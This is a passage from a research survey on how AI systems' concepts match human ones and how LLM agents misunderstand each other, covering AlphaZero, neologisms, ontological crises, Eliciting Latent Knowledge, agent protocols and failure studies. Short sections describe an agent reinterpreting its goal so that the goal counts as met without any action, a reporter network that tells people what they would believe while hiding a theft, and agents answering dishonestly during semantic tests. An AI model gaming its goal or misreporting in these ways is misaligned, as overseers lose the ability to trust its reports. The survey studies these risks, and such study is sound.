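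Judged by the moves the grandmasters chose, some of the concepts passed from AlphaZero to them, but we can't tell whether they learned the same concepts or different ones that lead to the same moves in these puzzles. The third step removed the concepts that were hardest to teach, so we can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It also helped that experts could judge a chess plan by playing it out.

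### New words for machine concepts

In other subjects, people may need a name for a machine's concept before they can discuss it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. For example, researchers found a unit in a network that responded differently to positive and negative reviews, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the unit probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways they hadn't examined. A useful new word would be short, apply in many situations and combine with existing words.

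Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between machine and human concepts, since they can do things that people don't yet know how to do. The convergence argument suggests instead that larger models will come to share our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may be enough to express a new concept, but point out how awkward conversation would be if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one. This example shows that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that existing words are insufficient.

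In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers representing that word. Each training example used the word to ask for a particular kind of answer, such as a single sentence, and supplied an answer of that kind.

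The researchers then asked the model to describe the new word or list synonyms, and replaced the word in requests with these descriptions or synonyms. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is behaviour that matches the training examples.

| Intended concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
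| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words usually worked, but the model's descriptions suggest that a word's learned meaning may differ from the intended one. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word on answers that were deliberately incorrect. The model described them as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with truncated sentences and missing words. But a wrong answer can be complete and coherent. The model may have learned a broader concept of bad answers, or it may have learned the intended concept and described it badly, and its answers could score high for wrongness in either case.

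One synonym for the one-sentence word was "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't normally use it to ask for brevity. Like English that has drifted, such words could mislead a person reading agents' messages, even if the agents had never trained together.

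### When the ontology behind a goal changes

Changing an agent's concepts is more serious when its goal depends on them. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents that choose actions by predicting and scoring their results. Here an agent's ontology is its model of the world, which no one needs to have written down. If the agent replaces this model with a better one, its goal may refer to things that are not in the new model. The agent then has to reinterpret the goal before it can plan.

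Suppose B's goal is to thank every reviewer, and its new model of conferences has no reviewers. It represents separate contributions, such as reading a paper, checking its statistics or correcting a report drafted by a language model. B could score a new state s′ by relating it to the old states s:

U_new(s′) = Σₛ P(s | s′) × U_old(s)

U_old is the old score, and P(s | s′) is the weight B gives to the old state s as an interpretation of s′. Someone has to supply these weights. If 80 people wrote whole reports and 40 only checked statistics, B will thank 80 or 120 people depending on whether checking statistics counts as reviewing. If B could pick the interpretation with the highest score, it could decide that nobody is a reviewer and count every reviewer as thanked without sending any notes.

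This is hard because the old goal may not determine the answer. Its author never had to decide whether someone who checks statistics is a reviewer, and two ways of extending the goal to new cases can agree on every past case. Learning more about conferences won't show which one the author would have wanted.

However, people's goals often survive such changes. When chemists discovered that water consists of molecules, people who wanted a drink of water still wanted the same thing. A new model often explains the old categories instead of discarding them, and then a complex correspondence can define each old term in the new vocabulary. If the definitions are exact, the goal carries over unchanged. Goals that use broad categories are probably safer than goals that depend on borderline cases. An agent could also keep its old model and ask a person whenever the possible interpretations of a goal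 would lead to different actions.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

Even if a goal stays the same, people may be unable to check whether a system has achieved it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera. A person who saw the predicted video would think the diamond was safe, even though the system's activations could contain information about the theft.

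Developers could train a second network, a reporter, to read those activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would reward it for correct answers in cases that people can judge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the information in the activations into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer.

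Both reporters give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the training can't distinguish them. They differ when the diamond has been stolen and the camera shows a picture of it, but people would then label the wrong answer as correct. This is the main reason to think the problem is hard. More examples of the same kind don't help, and the simulator might even be easier to learn if the system's concepts are very different from ours.

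The best evidence that translation may be manageable comes from chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. If a system develops human concepts because they are useful, a direct translator may need only a simple map, and training that favours simple solutions might find the translator before it finds the simulator.

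Results from another chess network are less encouraging. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The network's better play came from the deeper layers, so the knowledge people most want to extract may be harder to translate. In both chess studies, people could also label the concepts correctly, which they could not do for the stolen diamond.

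## Language-model agents: a shared language without agreed definitions

A neural network's internal concepts may have no names, but agents built on language models mostly write to each other in English or another human language. This suggests an argument that they no longer need ontology matching:

1. The agents share a natural language.
2. They learned it from much the same text.
3. So they have the same concepts for its words.
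4. So nothing needs matching when one agent sends another a message.

The argument works well for common words and ordinary tasks. If A asks B to sort receipts by date, they are unlikely to disagree about what a date is. Results from earlier sections also support the argument. GPT-5.2 found every correct column match in nine datasets on well-known topics, and six language models ranked the similarities within a category almost identically.

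Many terms have several established definitions, and a model that learned from public text will know most of them. Two agents can know all the same definitions of "reviewer" and still apply different ones, so somebody still has to find out which definition each agent is using.

Suppose a regulator's agent asks two banks' agents what share of their loans is non-performing. Each bank has 1,000 loans, of which 30 are at least 90 days overdue and another 20 are up to date but unlikely to be repaid. One bank counts only the overdue loans and reports 3%. The other counts both groups and reports 5%, although the two banks' loans are in the same condition. The figures could also differ if one bank counted loans as overdue after 60 days instead of 90.

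In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that sets policy and tells another to "flag high-risk cases". If the first agent means any case that raises a concern and the second flags only severe ones, real threats can get through while both appear to enforce the same policy. This can happen even when both agents use the same model because, as Schoenegger and colleagues point out, copies of a model can come to use a term differently after separate fine-tuning, separate updates or different standing instructions from their developers.

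Messages also depend on private context. "Send it to the usual people" is clear to someone who has read the previous emails, but an agent that sees only this message has to guess. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses the term "interpretation-level misalignment" for cases where an agent picks one reading of a vague request and acts on it without asking. In its example, an agent takes an instruction to mean that it should pay overdue tickets automatically, although the user never said so.

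The most direct evidence against the argument is Vernie and Grabmair's test of nine recent language models on EU law. All the models were given the same provisions, but only about half of the comparable pairs of decision trees always gave the same verdict.

### What current protocols check

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 protocols for communication between agents and divides their functions into three layers. The communication layer delivers messages, the syntactic layer sets their format, and the semantic layer helps both sides interpret them the same way. The table shows part of the paper's assessment of four protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects models to tools and data. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Agora lets agents negotiate the format and meaning of their messages, and the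 Agent Network Protocol (ANP) helps agents find and identify each other on the open web.

| Layer | Function | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| communication | transport | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| syntactic | message schema | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| syntactic | error handling | yes | yes | partial | partial |
| semantic | clarification | no | yes | yes | no |
| semantic | context alignment | no | yes | yes | yes |
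| semantic | verification | no | partial | yes | yes |

Of the 18 protocols, 13 explicitly support transport, but Yuan and colleagues name only A2A, Agora and PXP as giving relatively explicit support for clarification. They based these ratings mainly on the official specifications, so the ratings don't measure how well agents using these protocols understand each other.

A single request shows where the checks stop. Suppose B's developers offer its mailing function as an MCP tool called thank_group.

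1. B's server publishes a schema for the tool. It requires one argument, "group", whose value must be "authors" or "reviewers".
2. A sends a request with an identification number, the name of the tool and the argument "reviewers".
3. The transport delivers the request intact.
4. B's server confirms that the request has the right fields and that the tool exists.
5. The server compares the argument with the schema and finds that "reviewers" is an allowed value.
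6. The tool looks up B's own Reviewer class and writes to 80 people.
7. The server returns a result with the same identification number and no error.

Nothing between steps 5 and 6 checks what the request means. The schema allows the string "reviewers" but doesn't connect that string to the 120 people A has in mind. B's developers can describe the tool in plain words, and a description such as "thanks members of the programme committee" might alert A to the difference. But MCP doesn't check that the description is precise or that A has interpreted it correctly.

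Under A2A, B could ask a question before acting. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an agent that receives a request to book a flight to Springfield asks whether the sender means the one in Illinois or the one in Massachusetts. But B has no reason to ask about "reviewers", because it has only one class with that name.

### What studies of failure count

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of agents working together in seven software frameworks. The systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. Human experts developed a list of 14 kinds of failure and agreed closely when applying it (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then labelled all the records. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the overall failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

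People often cite this study as evidence that agents misunderstand each other, because 32.3% of the failures belong to a category called inter-agent misalignment. An earlier version gave 36.94%, the figure that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats. But the category contains several different problems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists these shares, which match those of Cemri and colleagues:

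| Failure | Share of all failures | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| an agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 13.2% | one agent's inconsistency |
| the agents drift away from the task | 7.4% | planning |
| an agent doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | meaning or missing facts |
| an agent restarts the conversation | 2.2% | lost context |
| an agent ignores another's input | 1.9% | coordination |
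| an agent withholds information | 0.8% | missing facts |

Only the failure to ask for clarification is clearly related to meaning, and even that may involve missing facts. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a phone agent knew what kind of username a login required but didn't tell the supervising agent, which didn't ask. This could happen even if both agents agreed on what "username" means. Misread terms may also have caused some failures in other categories, such as the 11.8% where an agent disobeyed the task specification. The true rate of misunderstanding could therefore be higher or lower than these counts suggest.

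Format errors can inflate such counts too. *MASLab* (2025) reports that when one multi-agent method ran on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, answers in the wrong format accounted for 57% of its failures on a set of mathematics problems and 22% on a set of hard science questions.

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the problems that developers and users report. They collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 open-source projects, all from before mid-November 2025. A language model and then a human reviewer narrowed these to 944 that concerned several agents working together.

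Of the 944 reports, 22.0% described problems with running and coordinating agents, and 14.7% described problems with memory and stored state. Only 2.6%, or about 25 reports, described communication problems. Twelve of these involved messages in the wrong format and six involved failed connections. The type of communication problem closest to a difference in meaning was a wrongly assigned role, which led the next agent to misinterpret the context.

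The low figure doesn't show that misunderstandings are rare. A malformed message usually stops a program, so somebody reports it, but if B thanks 80 people and returns a normal result, there is no error to report.

### When agents have different information

Agents that agree on every definition can still fail because each lacks facts that the other has. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a tabletop game in which two agents have to put objects into four bins. A set of rules, such as "the bear and the car go in the same row", determines the right bin for each object. Each agent knows only some of the rules and can reach only part of the table.

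Peng and colleagues trained small models for four versions of the game, which differed in what the agents could communicate. The table shows the success rates of their selected Llama 3.1 models over 300 new games. The last column shows the results when a program filtered out moves that broke the rules or conflicted with information the agents already had.

| What both agents could do | Success | Success with the filter |
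|---|---|---|
| volunteer information and ask for it | 59% | 89% |
| ask, and answer when asked | 57% | 83% |
| volunteer information only | 37% | 65% |
| neither | 85% | 94% |

Agents that could ask for information did much better than agents that could only volunteer it. When agents could only volunteer information, 79% of what they shared was redundant. With the filter, all four mismatched pairings that Peng and colleagues tested did worse than two agents that could both ask and volunteer. The worst pair, in which one agent could only volunteer information and the other could share it only when asked, succeeded in 41% of games.

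The silent agents had the highest scores because they could move objects by trial and error and these Llama models had memorised likely moves. Their scores therefore don't show that they coordinated best. In a further test, 30 people played 360 games with the agents. They won about as often with the silent agent (91%) as with the one that could both ask for and volunteer information (92%), and in about the same number of steps. But the silent agent had 3.6 placements rejected per game, compared with 1.9 for the other, and people found its behaviour the most confusing.

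Trial and error works in this game because a wrong placement is visible and wastes only one move. If an agent gives the wrong person access to a confidential paper, revoking the access doesn't undo the harm.

### Undetected misunderstanding

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) combines research from nine fields, including linguistics, psychology and engineering. Abbaschian counts a difference between the intended meaning and the meaning the recipient reconstructs as a misunderstanding only if it is large enough to change what somebody does.

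Of the eleven mechanisms the paper describes, eight usually create a difference in meaning and two usually make it worse. The last, a failure of repair, determines whether anyone notices and corrects the difference. Better wording reduces the number of misunderstandings but doesn't help anyone notice those that remain. A more fluent agent could cause fewer misunderstandings but make a larger share of them go unnoticed.

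Abbaschian cites research by Dingemanse and colleagues, who found that somebody in a conversation starts a repair, for example by asking "Who?", about once every 1.4 minutes. Abbaschian also cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, according to which people are less likely to start a repair when they know that their partner is an artificial agent. That study predates today's language models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

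Chains of agents remove more of these opportunities. In Abbaschian's invented example, a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant chooses the more drastic reading. The ministry's assistant then takes the letter as an order instead of a question, and the minister reads an unhedged summary and thinks the matter is urgent.

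In a direct conversation, the minister might have asked "Do you want us to do this now?" and the head of state could have said no. In the chain, the ministry's assistant could ask only another assistant, which doesn't know the answer either. An agent further along can't compare the message with the original intention because it has seen only the latest version.

Misreadings accumulate along a chain, as wrong correspondences do, but correction slows this considerably. If each of four handovers independently introduces a misreading 5% of the time, the chance of at least one is about 19%. If somebody at each handover catches 80% of the misreadings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%.

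Abbaschian's paper is conceptual, its evidence comes from research on people, and the way errors grow along chains is outside its scope. Abbaschian also goes too far in claiming that an AI agent cannot notice its own misreading, since current agents can ask questions and revise their answers.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that agents often recover from errors. They compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. In each debate, several language models discussed a question over more than one round. Errors occurred in 91% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But the agents kept to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones.

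Teams whose agents all used the same model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more often failed to recover. Pitre and colleagues suggest that such agents coordinate easily but share blind spots. If so, shared concepts also make shared mistakes harder to notice. Enlarging the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%.

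The agents in these debates ran on open-weight models, several of them small or old. A wrong framing is often a mistake in reasoning rather than a difference in definitions. But more reasoning alone may not be enough. *Global Coherence* (2026) studied teams that fail even though every agent is right given what it knows. The changes it tested to the models' reasoning didn't remove these failures, but making the system keep the missing information did.

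### Comparing the remedies

Researchers and developers have proposed four main ways to deal with terms that agents define differently.

| Remedy | Effect on the reviewer error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| shared ontology | prevents it if both agents use the same class | building and maintaining the ontology |
| definitions sent with messages | exposes it if B compares A's definition with its own | writing the definitions and processing longer messages |
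| clarification questions | expose it if B suspects a difference | delay, and interruptions for people |
| worked cases | expose it if some cases involve outside experts | dozens of tests per term, repeated after changes |

**Shared ontologies.** Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026), in *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, argue that agents in a company, bank or hospital should work from one explicit model of their world. Each agent would read the same records and change them only through actions that the ontology declares. This would prevent the agents' views of the organisation from diverging, and people could trace decisions more easily.

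Mantsivoda and Gavrilina limit this proposal to stable settings with explicit rules and records that all agents can inspect. They don't recommend it where new kinds of things keep appearing. They report no experiments and are presenting their own platform, Ontobox, but their conditions are sensible. A company can define "reviewer" for all its agents, but A and B come from different companies, and nobody has authority over both. Yuan and colleagues note that earlier agent languages depended on handcrafted ontologies and were often too rigid for open settings.

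**Definitions sent with messages.** In Agora, agents can first discuss a task in ordinary language and then record its terms, units and conditions for success in a protocol document. Later messages refer to this document by a code computed from its text, so changing the text changes the code. An agent that often handles the same request can write a conventional program to handle it without the language model, which saves money. ANP instead lets agents link the terms in their messages to public vocabularies, and one of the 2026 Internet-Drafts also attaches descriptions of meaning to messages.

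If A's message defined reviewers as "everyone who wrote a review", B could see that its own class was too narrow. But A would have to realise that the word needs defining. Defining every word would be impractical, and B may interpret the words in a definition differently from A. If A links to a public vocabulary, B can tell which definition A has named, but A's data may not follow it.

Agents can wait to ask clarification questions about a term until they need it. *Liquid Interfaces* (Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel, 2026) takes this approach furthest. It argues that agreeing on vocabularies in advance will "scale poorly" when unfamiliar agents keep joining and their abilities keep changing. It proposes that agents negotiate meaning for each task and discard the agreement afterwards, so that no one has to maintain it.

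Their paper describes the design and leaves performance tests to later work. When agents discard an agreement, they have to negotiate again the next time and may repeat a mistake they have already corrected. Agora avoids this by keeping the agreed document.

Questions don't help if the person who made the request can't answer them. In another of Abbaschian's examples, a manager asks a colleague to "look into the Henderson account" and gets a risk analysis. The manager says this isn't what was needed but can't say what was. Questions also depend on the receiver noticing a problem, which B doesn't. A routine confirmation would work better here. If B had to state its plan before every large mailing, it would tell A that it was going to thank 80 people, and A could see that 40 were missing.

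Schoenegger and colleagues propose testing terms before agents rely on them. Their method uses Quine's idea of stimulus meaning, the pattern of cases in which a speaker accepts or rejects a term. Two agents judge the same cases, and a public record stores their answers. A term passes if the statistical upper limit on the agents' rate of disagreement is below a chosen threshold and both agents give a definite answer often enough. For important decisions, the agents use only terms that have passed.

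If the agents never disagree in k cases, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

u = 2.71 / (k + 2.71)

A term therefore needs at least 52 cases without a disagreement to meet a threshold of 5%, and 268 to meet one of 1%. Testing 52 cases would be enough to find the reviewer error. A and B disagree about all 40 outside experts among the conference's 500 attendees, and a random sample of 52 attendees has only about a 1% chance of including none of those experts.

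Schoenegger and colleagues tried the method on two copies of a small Qwen model that they had trained to moderate content differently. Only two of the six terms, "benign" and "sensitive", passed. Disagreement on new cases was 5.3% for all six terms and 2.6% for the two that passed. With only 50 new cases, the 2.6% reflects just one or two disagreements.

The main drawback is a smaller vocabulary. In simulations where both agents followed the same policy and differed only by random noise, an average of 3.8 of six terms passed the tests. When their policies were unrelated, no term passed in 95 of 100 runs. Agents also have to repeat the tests, because updating either agent can change how that agent uses a term.

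Testing single terms can miss differences in longer expressions. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree on "high-risk". The method also assumes that agents answer honestly during the tests. In February 2026, its designers thought sustained deception was probably beyond the systems of the time, but they recommended surprise tests as agents become more capable.
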